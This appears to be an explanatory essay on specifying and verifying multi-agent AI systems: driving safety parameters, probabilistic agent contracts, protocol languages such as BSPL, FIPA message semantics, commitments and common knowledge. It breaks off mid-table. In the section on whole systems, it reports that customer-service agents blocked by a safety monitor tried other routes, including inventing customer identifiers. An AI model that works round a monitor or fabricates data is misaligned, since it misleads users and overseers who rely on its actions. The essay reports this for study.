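With a response time of 1 second, the rear car covers 81.5 metres before it stops. A front car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres, and one that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 33.3 metres. Assuming the lower rate shortens the required gap by 8.3 metres. If the rear car keeps only the shorter gap and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², then in the worst case the rear car will hit it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h), unless the rear car brakes harder than the comfortable rate.

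The last row uses sample values that Hasuo quotes from earlier work. Cutting the response time to 0.3 seconds shortens the distance by more than 22 metres, but the manufacturer has to build a faster system to achieve this, and it can test whether it has succeeded. Lowering b_front also shortens the distance, but only by expecting more of other people.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that RSS is both safe and optimal for motion along the lane. It also translated the model into Python code to compare it with simulated traffic. The theorem assumes that the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s², which a proof of this kind cannot establish.

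### Who should choose the numbers

When Hasuo wrote in 2022, standards bodies were working towards IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that automated driving systems should make about other road users. A common list makes it harder for a developer to overlook an assumption. The list can include, for example, how hard the car in front might brake, but somebody still has to decide whether to allow for 6 or 8 m/s².

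Manufacturers are the natural choice to specify the response time, acceleration and braking of their own cars, which they can test. They are a worse choice for b_front, because they benefit from a low figure, which lets their cars follow more closely and may also protect them in court. Hasuo concludes from RSS that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the principles. If the official figure is 6 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the manufacturer of the car behind can argue that its car did nothing wrong, so the choice of figure can determine who pays for the crash.

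Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers and regulators to agree on the values early. The right values may differ from place to place. Hasuo expects them to depend on traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which recasts RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. A presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, also describes the unwritten rules of the road as culturally dependent, though it recommends RSS to regulators as a benchmark. This variation is a reason to set the values country by country, not to leave them to each company. If two manufacturers used different figures on the same road, other drivers and the manufacturers themselves would not know what was expected of them.

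Another objection is that regulators will be too cautious, because the public blames them for crashes and not for traffic jams. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic. If we ignore the length of the cars, increasing the gaps from 48.2 to 56.5 metres in a lane moving at 20 m/s cuts its flow from about 1,495 cars an hour to about 1,275, or by 15 per cent. Measuring how hard people brake would help, but someone would still have to decide how rare a harder stop must be before everyone may ignore it, which is a judgement about acceptable risk.

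Human drivers also never agreed to follow the RSS rules. Hasuo accepts that some will break them but says RSS is still useful for working out who was liable. That is a fair answer for insurers, but it doesn't protect the people in the cars. This strengthens the case for giving those who would bear the loss a say in the assumed figure, through a public body in the case of public roads. The same reasoning applies to the glove purchase, although it has no regulator. If the buyer's agent assumes that deliveries are never more than two hours late, the hospital will run short when one is five hours late. The hospital should therefore choose that figure, not the carrier or the company that built the agent.

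### Contracts for agents that behave probabilistically

An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request on different days. This makes it hard for the agent to meet a contract that every possible behaviour must satisfy, and testing can never fully confirm that it does.

One remedy is to accept a wider range of outcomes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts for business agents that specify the caller's authority, the evidence the agent needs, the request, the acceptable outcomes, how to grade the run, and a set of limits. Any of the acceptable outcomes satisfies the contract. For example, if a quote does not mention tax, the buyer's agent could ask the seller, decline to order, or pass the decision to a person, and all three could be acceptable.

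Another is to require success only with a stated probability. In the Agent Behavioral Contracts framework, as Bhardwaj and colleagues set it out, a contract contains preconditions on the starting state, hard constraints that the agent must never break, soft constraints that it may break briefly, and actions for recovering from a soft breach. The soft score is the fraction of soft constraints that hold at a given turn. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session if, given that the preconditions were true at the start:

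- the probability that it breaks no hard constraint at any turn is at least p; and
- the probability that, every time the soft score falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k turns is also at least p.

Suppose the buyer's agent has a hard constraint against exceeding the budget and ten soft ones, such as replying within five minutes and quoting the order number. With p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 3, the agent must stay within the budget in at least 95 per cent of sessions. It must also recover within three turns whenever fewer than eight of the ten soft constraints hold, again in at least 95 per cent of sessions. The two conditions can fail in different sessions, so the definition guarantees only that both hold in at least 90 per cent of sessions.

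The hard condition covers the whole session, so it is stricter than it may look. An agent with an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a hard constraint on each turn would get through 20 turns without a breach only about 82 per cent of the time.

For agents that work with others, the main weakness is that the preconditions cover only the starting state. The seller's agent cannot list Wednesday's collection as a precondition because it has not happened yet. Instead, the carrier's conduct is part of the conditions under which p was measured. If the seller's agent scored 0.97 while working with a punctual carrier, that figure may not hold with a different carrier, and the contract would not indicate this.

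Published descriptions of the three numbers also disagree. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies, gives a version in which k is a number of consecutive observations, the share that pass must exceed p, and a measure of behavioural drift must stay below δ. With p = 0.95 and k = 3, all three observations would have to pass, and the agent would get no time to recover. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention another version, in which the soft score may never fall by more than δ. Two companies could therefore sign a contract with the same three numbers and expect different things, so the contract should also include the definition.

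The original framework estimated the combined reliability of several agents by multiplying their individual reliabilities. This is valid only under an independence condition, which Bhardwaj and colleagues later tested and rejected for agents that share a model.

### A chain of three layers

In May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues proposed a way to combine probabilistic contracts within a single agent. They argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their design has three layers, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In their example, a caregiver tells a care robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and to bring water if needed.

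The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules before the robot senses its surroundings. It would reject a plan that left out the water. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in its current surroundings. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use a dimly lit corridor at limited speed. The functional layer controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

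If p_U, p_O and p_F are the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees, the simplest bound is:

probability that all three hold ≥ max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2)

If three layers each succeed with probability 0.98, the probability that all three succeed is at least 0.94, no matter how their failures are related. At 0.6 each, the lower bound is zero, so there is no guarantee. The exact probability is p_U multiplied by the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer did, and then by the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both others did. This formula is true of any three events, but the design lets engineers estimate each factor separately.

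The paper also gives a tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, this bound can be too high. Suppose three layers each work 90 per cent of the time and always fail together. The true probability that all three work is 0.9, but the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Subtracting the probability that all three fail at once corrects the error. The mistake matters because it occurs under the risk the paper describes, where several layers rely on one language model and a single fault in it disables them all.

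Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods for estimating the probabilities do not apply directly, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. If a company replaces the underlying model, the contracts stay the same but someone must estimate all the probabilities again. The design also covers only one agent. For several, they suggest adding a layer that traces each incoming instruction back to a verified person, because one agent can mislead another through messages that each look harmless. The three layers avoid the problem of circular promises by acting in a fixed order, but the buyer, seller and carrier have no such order.

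### Contracts for roles and budgets

Some developers use simpler contracts, with no logic or probabilities. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes SEMAP, a system for teams of language-model agents that write and check software. Each role's contract consists of a name, the items the role must receive and the items it must produce. A reviewer's contract, for example, might require code as input and a review log as output. SEMAP also gives messages a fixed structure and requires the work to pass a check before it moves to the next stage.

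Mao and colleagues compared SEMAP with teams that lacked these features, using another language model to count and classify the failures. On short programming problems, failures fell from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3. On larger programs, they fell from 67 to 29 with DeepSeek-V3 but only from 103 to 90 with GPT-4.1-nano. In the GPT-4.1-nano case, failures due to vague specifications fell only from 48 to 46. The comparison tested the contracts, message format and staged checks only together, so it doesn't show how much the contracts contributed. An input-output contract is also easy to satisfy with poor work. For example, a reviewer can meet its contract by returning a review log with no useful content.

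*Agent Contracts* (2026) adds limits on resources and time, with conservation laws for delegation. Under such a law, a buyer's agent with £2,000 to spend could not give two helpers £1,500 each. Without it, each helper might stay within its own limit while their total spending exceeded £2,000. Model providers would have to add support for halting a model partway through a task before a contract could enforce its limits at that point.

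### What is missing for whole systems

The systematic survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. None of the studies offers a general method for verifying a multi-agent system from proofs about its parts. Contracts between components are standard for verifying other concurrent systems, but the survey lists adapting them to agents with unpredictable outputs as an open problem.

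Part of the difficulty is mathematical. The computation needed to check a model of one agent can grow manageably with the model's size, but combining several agents into one system puts the problem in a harder complexity class. Some questions about what a group of agents can bring about are undecidable (no algorithm can answer every case) when the agents remember everything they have seen but cannot see one another's internal state. Agents from different companies roughly fit this description. Particular cases may still be solvable, but the two multi-agent studies in the survey avoided the issue by modelling the whole system as a single machine.

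It is also hard to write the contract correctly. When GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language on one benchmark, 96.1 per cent of the results were well formed, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the gap shows that a contract can pass a syntax check and still describe the wrong promise, in which case a proof based on it would give false reassurance.

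The survey also describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of customer-service agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, including inventing customer identifiers. This again shows the difference between safety and liveness, since an agent that the monitor keeps blocking may do no harm and still get nothing done. The experiment used two openly available models on one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its figures.

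In their review, Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", the lowest grade on a scale borrowed from medicine. A later check found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. For multi-agent systems, they recommend research on contracts between agents and on formal checks of the protocols agents use to exchange messages.

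## Protocols and commitments: what agents may infer from messages

A contract can oblige the seller's agent to deliver by noon on Friday once the buyer's agent confirms the order, but the two agents also need to agree on which message counts as a confirmation and what may follow it. A protocol specifies which messages agents may exchange, in what order and with what content. General standards such as A2A cover the exchange of tasks and results between agents from different companies, but the companies still need rules for the purchase itself.

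After a seller's agent sends a quote, a typical purchase protocol lets it assume that the buyer's next message about the order will be an acceptance or a rejection, that it will never receive both, and that an acceptance refers to the price it quoted. The agent cannot assume the buyer will reply, because such protocols mostly govern when an agent may send a message rather than when it must.

Silence is also hard to interpret. In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) describe a seller's agent that has shipped some goods and received no payment. The agent cannot tell whether the network delayed the payment or the buyer's agent never sent it. Software that resends lost data does not help if the payment was never sent. They instead give the seller's agent a rule to repeat the shipment notice once a day until the payment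 arrives or it has sent five reminders.

### State machines, charts and session types

A state machine lists the stages of a conversation and the messages that lead from one stage to the next. A simple purchase moves from "requested" to "quoted" and then to "accepted" or "rejected", and the current stage determines which messages are permitted. But separate agents do not share a current stage. While an acceptance is in transit, the buyer's agent is at "accepted" and the seller's agent is still at "quoted". HAPN, a notation in which one state machine can contain others, avoids this problem by assuming that sender and receiver act at the same moment, which is not true of messages between companies over the internet.

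A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each agent, with time running downwards, and an arrow for each message. The International Telecommunication Union standardized the notation. A chart shows the sequence of events at each agent and which messages each agent had to wait for, without requiring all agents to be at the same stage of the protocol. But one chart describes only one run, so designers need a way to combine the chart for an accepted order with the chart for a rejected one.

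Session types come from programming languages. An ordinary type limits the values a variable can hold, and a session type limits the messages a program can send and receive. The designer writes one global protocol in a language that uses session types, such as Scribble. A tool then projects it, deriving a local protocol for each party that contains only the messages that party sends or receives.

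| Global protocol | Buyer's part | Seller's part |
|---|---|---|
| Request, from buyer to seller | Send Request | Receive Request |
| Offer, from seller to buyer | Receive Offer | Send Offer |
| The buyer chooses to accept or reject | Make the choice | Learn the choice from the next message |
| If accepted: Accept, Deliver, Payment | Send Accept, receive Deliver, send Payment | Receive Accept, send Deliver, receive Payment |
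| If rejected: Reject | Send Reject | Receive Reject |

Each company can build its agent from its own column. This works only if the protocol is realizable, meaning that agents following their own columns together produce exactly the runs that the global protocol allows.

A third party makes this harder. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) explain in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* that session types generally require an agent that is not involved in a choice to behave consistently whichever way the choice goes. Suppose the carrier's agent receives loading instructions if the buyer accepts and nothing if the buyer rejects. It cannot tell a rejection from an acceptance whose instructions are late, so the protocol does not meet this requirement. This is a real mistake in the protocol, because after a rejection nobody tells the carrier to cancel the van it has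 booked for Wednesday.

### The purchase in BSPL

In Munindar Singh's Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), introduced in 2011, the designer states what information each message needs and produces, and the order of the messages follows from that. The protocol below adds a carrier to a two-party purchase from *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019).

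```
Purchase {
  role Buyer, Seller, Carrier
  parameter out ID key, out item, out price, out decision, out closed

  Buyer   -> Seller:  Request[out ID, out item]
  Seller  -> Carrier: Book[in ID, in item, out pickup]
  Carrier -> Seller:  Confirm[in ID, in pickup, out due]
  Seller  -> Buyer:   Quote[in ID, in item, in due, out price]
  Buyer   -> Seller:  Accept[in ID, in price, out decision, out address]
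  Buyer   -> Seller:  Reject[in ID, in price, out decision, out closed]
  Seller  -> Carrier: Load[in ID, in address, out label]
  Carrier -> Buyer:   Report[in ID, in label, out delivered]
  Buyer   -> Seller:  Pay[in ID, in price, in delivered, out closed]
}
```

The words in square brackets are parameters, the pieces of information a message carries. "In" means the sender must already know the value from messages it has sent or received. "Out" means the sender must not have a value yet and sets one by sending the message. "Key" marks the parameter that identifies each purchase. Within a purchase, each parameter can have only one value, so if order 17 is for gloves in the request, it cannot be for masks in the quote. A purchase is complete when every parameter in the third line of the listing has a value.

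These rules determine the order of events. The seller's agent can't send a quote until it learns from the carrier's confirmation when the goods are due. The carrier's agent can't send a delivery report without a label, and the seller's agent can't issue a label without the address that comes with an acceptance. If all three agents follow the protocol, the buyer's agent can infer from a delivery report that the seller received its acceptance and passed the order on. It can't infer that the boxes have arrived, because the carrier's agent could set "delivered" while they are still in the van.

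Accept and Reject exclude each other because both produce a value for "decision". Once the buyer's agent has accepted order 17, its own records contain a decision, so it can tell without information from anyone else that rejecting order 17 would break the rules.

Chopra and colleagues define two properties that a designer should check before anyone builds an agent. A protocol is safe if no run can give a parameter more than one value, and live if every run can complete. The listing is both safe and live, yet it contains the mistake about the van. A rejection gives values to "decision" and "closed", which completes the purchase without the carrier being told. One repair is to have Reject produce a reason instead of closing the order, and to add a message from the seller to the carrier, Cancel, that requires the reason and closes the order. A rejected purchase would then stay incomplete until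 the carrier had been told.

### When two agents can both set the outcome

Suppose the seller also wants to be able to withdraw a quote, and its programmers add one line:

```
  Seller -> Buyer: Withdraw[in ID, in price, out decision, out closed]
```

The protocol is now unsafe. After the quote, both agents know the price and neither has recorded a decision, so the buyer's agent may send Accept just as the seller's agent sends Withdraw. Both agents have followed the rules, and each message is correct according to its sender's records. But once the messages cross, the hospital expects gloves that the seller has released to another customer.

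A program called Tango looks for such runs automatically. In a deliberately faulty protocol from Chopra and colleagues, the buyer's payment and the seller's shipment notice both set the parameter "paid". In one run Tango found, the buyer's agent sends a request and a payment while the seller's agent receives the request and sends the shipment notice, so "paid" gets two values. Tango also found that the protocol could never finish, because no message produced a parameter required for completion. The corrected protocol has 12 full runs, but they differ only in the order of independent events, so Tango needs to check just one.

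To make the purchase safe again, the companies have to let one agent decide. If the buyer's agent decides, the seller's agent can ask to withdraw, but the seller bears the risk that the buyer insists on an outdated price. If the seller's agent decides instead, the buyer's agent can no longer treat its own acceptance as final and must wait for confirmation.

### The 2019 comparison of protocol languages

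Chopra and colleagues compared BSPL with Scribble, HAPN, Trace-C and Trace-F. In the last two languages, a formula describes the permitted sequences of messages. They tested the languages against seven criteria by writing small protocols and analysing what each language could express. The results for Trace-F assume that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent.

| Criterion | Scribble | Trace-C | Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
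|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several purchases under way at once | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Consistent information within a purchase | No | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| A sound basis for the social meaning of messages | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Messages that cross in transit | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| One agent taking part in several protocols | No | No | No | No | Yes |
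| Sending without waiting for the receiver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No reliance on the order of delivery | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In the test for crossing messages, the buyer may pay at any time after the request, and the seller may ship at any time after receiving it. Scribble and the Trace languages have to treat this as a choice between "payment first" and "shipment first". If the buyer's agent waits for the shipment, the seller's agent cannot know that it must go first, and both agents wait forever. These languages therefore reject an ordinary way of doing business. In BSPL, payment and shipment each need only the information in the request, so neither agent has to wait for the other.

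In the test of delivery order, the buyer's agent sends an acceptance to the seller and then a payment instruction to a bank, which transfers the money to the seller. The transfer can arrive before the acceptance because the two messages travel by different channels, even if each channel delivers its own messages in order. Trace-C and Trace-F reject this protocol. Scribble allows it but hides the transfer from the seller's agent until the acceptance arrives, so the agent cannot act on the money immediately.

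Singh designed BSPL, so its perfect score calls for some caution. The comparison also leaves out tools and popularity, and other teams have judged the languages differently. According to Chopra and colleagues, HAPN's designers considered BSPL "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". Researchers who work on trace expressions compared the languages for monitoring patients at home and found that trace expressions adapted to change better than BSPL and had better programming tools. Each team chose criteria on which its own language did well.

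A bank transfer can arrive before an acceptance that was sent earlier, and three companies that share no infrastructure need a protocol that handles this. BSPL makes revision harder because its values are permanent. To let a seller's agent revise a quote, the protocol needs a version number in its key and a message that makes one version final.

### Local programs for language-model agents

In April 2026 Bollig and colleagues presented a way to prove that a group of agents built on language models will not get stuck, whatever the models answer. The designer writes one global workflow made up of messages, actions, choices and loops. Its meaning is a set of message sequence charts. An action may be a call to a language model, a tool or a person, and the proofs treat it as a black box with typed inputs and outputs. Each choice or loop has an owner, the one agent that decides it.

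A program called ZipperGen derives a local program for each agent. When an agent makes a decision it owns, its local program sends a control message to every other agent that has something to do in any of the branches. In the glove purchase, the buyer's agent would own the choice between accepting and rejecting. The carrier's agent has work to do after an acceptance, so it would receive a control message in either case and learn of a rejection even if the designer had forgotten about the van.

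Control messages also keep events in order. In one example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and an executor, and both report to an orchestrator. The executor may finish first. If the orchestrator handled messages as they arrived, it could process the result before the review and then have no permitted way to continue. The planner therefore sends the orchestrator a control message to signal that a review is under way, and the orchestrator's program waits for the review before handling the result.

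Bollig and colleagues prove that deleting the control messages from the finished runs of the derived local programs leaves exactly the runs that the global workflow allows. They also prove that the programs are free of deadlock, because every partial run can be extended to a finished one. They checked both proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The proofs assume that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent and that every loop eventually ends. They don't cover a language model call that never returns, and the paper leaves timeouts to future work. They also don't guarantee that the computer running the agents will give each one a turn.

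They also don't cover the quality of the answers, which depends entirely on the model. ZipperGen can have a model write the workflow, and the team tested this with an arithmetic problem split among three calculator agents. GPT-4.1 produced a workflow that passed the checks on the first attempt in all ten trials, and all ten workflows ran, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero and returned −10 instead of 0. Seven of GPT-4o's eight accepted workflows gave the right answer, while three smaller models never passed the checks. Newer models have replaced all of these, but even with a better model, a proof that a workflow cannot deadlock would not show that its arithmetic is correct.

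For the glove purchase, the guarantee also requires each company to run the program derived for it, and the hospital cannot see what the carrier runs. A company can at least constrain its own agent with what Chopra and colleagues call a protocol filter, a component between the agent's reasoning and the network that blocks any message that breaks the protocol. Kiko, a later tool from the same group, gives the agent a list of the messages the protocol allows it to send and leaves it to fill in the missing values. Even if a language model filled them in, Kiko would stop it from rejecting an order it had already accepted.

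### What "inform" meant in FIPA's standard

Two agents can follow a protocol exactly and still disagree about what a message means. A "quote" may be an offer to sell or, as on a stock exchange, a report of the latest price. If the buyer's agent reads it as an offer and the seller's agent intended a report, they will disagree about whether the seller has to deliver.

Researchers in the 1990s tried to settle such questions with general-purpose languages for agents. KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme, gave agents standard ways to pass on facts and ask questions. Its design assumed that every agent keeps a store of beliefs and is cooperative, sincere and credulous, as Singh (2018) notes in *Service-Oriented Computing*. Projects interpreted KQML differently, and it split into dialects. FIPA, a standards body for agent technology, then proposed a language with formal definitions,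 which its supporters hoped would prevent a similar split.

FIPA defined messages by the sender's state of mind. To send an "inform" message properly, an agent must believe the statement, intend the receiver to believe it, and not think that the receiver already knows whether it is true. Singh and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge raised an objection that we can set out in three steps:

1. Whether an "inform" message complies with the standard depends on what its sender believes.
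2. The sender's beliefs are a private state that outsiders cannot see.
3. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the message complies.

FIPA's definition of an "inform" message requires the sender to believe what it states. Suppose the seller's agent informs the buyer's agent that 200 boxes are in stock when the shelf is empty. If its database showed 200 boxes, the seller's agent was mistaken but complied with the standard, whereas it did not comply if the database showed none. The message is the same in both cases, so the buyer's agent cannot tell from it whether the seller's agent complied.

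Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued for the weaker version of the second step, that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents with different designs and owners. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, made the stronger claim that even access to the program would not be enough, because nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs and intentions FIPA uses to programs in general. A data field labelled "beliefs" wouldn't solve this problem, since two programs can hold the same entry and act on it quite differently.

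The conclusion matters because companies adopt a standard so they can rely on one another's messages. *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (Wooldridge, 2000) calls a definition verifiable if an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms to it. FIPA had acknowledged that conformance testing was important.

### How far FIPA's side can answer

A defender of FIPA can reply that a definition is useful even if outsiders cannot enforce it. It gives programmers a common instruction, to have the agent assert only what its records support, and without one KQML split into dialects. An agent's conduct also provides some evidence of its beliefs. If the seller's agent informs one customer that it has 200 boxes and, a second later, informs another that it has none, an auditor has good reason to suspect that one of the messages was insincere. FIPA also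 published a few interaction protocols, and an outsider can check the order of messages against them without knowing any agent's beliefs, although FIPA described the protocols in an informal notation.

A language can also define the private state more precisely, so that anyone with the program can check it. Wooldridge proposed one in which the sender of an "inform" message must know the statement. An agent knows a statement, in this sense, if it is true in every situation where the agent's memory and place in the program would be the same as they are now. Checking compliance then means checking a property of the program. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later showed how software could do this automatically for agents written in a language that represents beliefs explicitly.

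Wooldridge's definition, however, strictly requires that anything an agent knows be true. If a thief can take boxes from the warehouse without changing the database, the seller's agent never knows that the boxes are there, so it could never properly inform anyone about its stock. The check also requires the program, which the seller will not give the hospital. The objection therefore succeeds for agents owned by different companies. It is weaker within one company, though having the code may not reveal what a learned agent believes.

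FIPA's definition also fits commerce badly for reasons unrelated to checking. After a negotiation, it may be useful for the seller's agent to repeat the agreed price for the record. But it cannot properly "inform" the buyer's agent of the price, because it believes the buyer's agent already knows it. An agent that bargains for its owner may also have good reasons not to share everything it believes.

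### Commitments as public facts

Singh's alternative was to define a message by what it changes between the parties. When a football referee calls "foul", the call changes the state of the game, and a player who shouts the same word changes nothing. In the same way, a quote can create a promise whatever the seller's agent privately intends. Researchers write such a promise, or commitment, as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

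which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. A message creates the commitment. When the condition comes true, the commitment is detached, and the debtor now owes the result outright. It is discharged when the result comes about and violated if the deadline for the result passes first. If the condition doesn't come true in time, the commitment expires and the debtor owes nothing. The creditor can also release the debtor, and the parties may agree on rules for when a debtor can cancel.

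A commitment resembles a contract in the earlier sense, with the condition as the assumption and the result as the guarantee. But a commitment names the party to whom the debtor owes the result, and messages create and change it during the run. The glove purchase has three main commitments:

- C(seller, buyer, Accept within two hours of Quote, Report by noon on Friday)
- C(buyer, seller, Report by noon on Friday, Pay within three days of Report)
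- C(carrier, seller, Load by the end of Wednesday, Report by noon on Friday)

The table follows them through a purchase in which everything goes well.

| Event | Seller's commitment to deliver | Buyer's commitment to pay | Carrier's commitment to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00: Confirm | None yet | None yet | Created |
| Monday 10:05: Quote | Created | None yet | Awaiting Load |
| Monday 11:30: Accept | Detached | Created | Awaiting Load |
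| Wednesday 14:00: Load | Detached | Awaiting Report | Detached |
| Friday 11:00: Report | Discharged | Detached | Discharged |
| Friday 15:00: Pay | Discharged | Discharged | Discharged |

If noon on Friday passes without a report, the seller has violated its commitment to the buyer and the carrier has violated its commitment to the seller. The buyer's commitment expires, so the hospital owes nothing under it. If the companies want late deliveries to earn a reduced payment, they need another commitment.

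An observer can work this out without guessing at an agent's beliefs, but only if it has seen the relevant messages. In the BSPL listing, the delivery report goes only to the buyer. If no payment arrives, the seller, who is the creditor, cannot tell whether the buyer has violated its commitment or the commitment has expired because no report came. Sending the seller a copy of each report would solve this. An auditor can find similar gaps by checking whether each commitment's creditor receives every message that changes the commitment's state.

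Commitments also depend on the protocol to distinguish one purchase from another. If the hospital has two glove orders open, a payment for order 17 must not discharge the commitment to pay for order 18. Chopra and colleagues argue that a protocol language therefore needs keys and consistent values, and they show how a payment commitment can take both from a BSPL purchase.

### What commitments leave out

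Commitments change only in response to messages, so a false delivery report discharges the seller's and carrier's commitments just as a true one would. The companies could instead make the discharge depend on a receipt from the hospital's loading bay, but then the seller would have to trust the hospital not to withhold it. Unless the companies find a witness that both sides trust, one side has to rely on the other's honesty.

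Insincere promises are equally hard to detect. A seller's agent that never means to deliver creates the same commitment on Monday as an honest one, and their records are identical until noon on Friday, by which time the hospital may have run out of gloves. Making a commitment also doesn't test whether the agent can keep it, so the carrier's agent can commit to a Wednesday collection when the company has no van free.

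FIPA's approach at least addressed what the other agents believe and intend to do, which is the information the buyer's agent most needs on Monday. A commitment settles who is at fault if those agents fail and may give the buyer a claim to compensation. To judge how likely they are to fail, the buyer's agent needs other evidence, such as their past deliveries or the penalty they would pay.

Expectations that nobody has stated in a message create no commitment. The hospital may assume that the gloves will be the same size as last time, but if the order specified only 200 boxes of examination gloves, the seller can send a size that fits few of the staff and still discharge its commitment.

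## Assumptions about other agents' assumptions

When the hospital orders 200 boxes of examination gloves without giving a size, the size it receives depends on what the seller's agent thinks the hospital is assuming. Suppose the last order was for medium gloves. If the seller's agent thinks the hospital expects the same again, it will send medium. If it thinks the hospital would have named a size if size mattered, it will send whichever size is cheapest.

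*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) describes a planning program that takes into account what each agent knows. In its example, a woman going on holiday wants to lend her flat to a friend. She could leave the key under the doormat, and he could use it to open the door. Every step of this plan is possible, but he doesn't know where the key is, so she can't expect him to look there. The program checks each step from the viewpoint of the agent who must carry it out, so it rejects this plan and accepts one in which she also phones him to say where the key is. She doesn't have to tell him to use it, because she knows he can work that out.

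### Mutual and common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define what a group of communicating computers knows. They mostly use "know" much as Wooldridge does, so an agent knows a statement φ if φ is true in every situation that fits what it has observed. For a group of agents:

- Eφ means that every agent in the group knows φ. This is mutual knowledge.
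- E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ. Each further level adds another "everyone knows that", so Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ).
- Cφ means that φ is common knowledge, so that Eᵏφ is true for every k, without end.

Some tasks need an exact number of levels of reasoning about other agents. In a well-known puzzle, some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The children reason perfectly and answer honestly, all at the same time. A single muddy child would see no mud and answer "yes" at the first question. If two are muddy, each sees the other and answers "no" the first time. Each then realises from the other's "no" that the other also saw mud, so both answer "yes" the second time. In general, k muddy children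 answer "yes" at the kth question.

With two muddy children, everyone could already see that someone was muddy, but neither muddy child knew that the other knew it, since each thought they might be clean themselves. The father's public announcement let each of them know that the other knew. Secretly telling each child separately would not have done this.

### The coordinated attack problem

Other tasks need common knowledge, and no finite number of levels is enough. For example, suppose two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

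General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but now B doesn't know whether A received it, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but would then be in the same position as B was. Halpern and Moses show by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough:

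1. If no message arrives, B knows of no plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message then attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message fails to arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k messages were enough, which contradicts step 2.

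The only protocol that rules out a lone attack is one in which neither general ever attacks. This is true even if the attacks don't have to be simultaneous. Halpern and Moses prove that if a protocol guarantees that whenever one general attacks, the other eventually will, then neither attacks.

They also explain the result in terms of knowledge. They prove that generals who follow a correct protocol must have common knowledge of the attack when they attack, and that messages cannot create common knowledge if any of them might fail to arrive. If a fact is common knowledge, every agent knows that it is common knowledge. The sender of the last message observes the same things whether or not it arrives, so the fact must also be common knowledge in a run where it does not arrive. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn. A fact can therefore become common knowledge only if it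 would have done so without any messages, as the time of day does for agents that share a clock.

Uncertainty about timing can have the same effect even when every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly five minutes to arrive, and has no timestamp. The sender must wait five minutes to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell which delay occurred, so it must wait five minutes after the message arrives to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another five minutes, so the two agents can reach only 12 levels in an hour.

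### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even with very many levels of mutual knowledge, agents can choose differently than they would with common knowledge. The version below adapts his game to the glove purchase, with invented payoffs. The seller's and carrier's agents must each prepare for either the usual Wednesday collection or a special one on Tuesday. One week in four, the hospital needs gloves urgently and Tuesday is better. Only the seller's agent learns whether the need is urgent that week.

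| Choices | Ordinary week | Urgent week |
|---|---|---|
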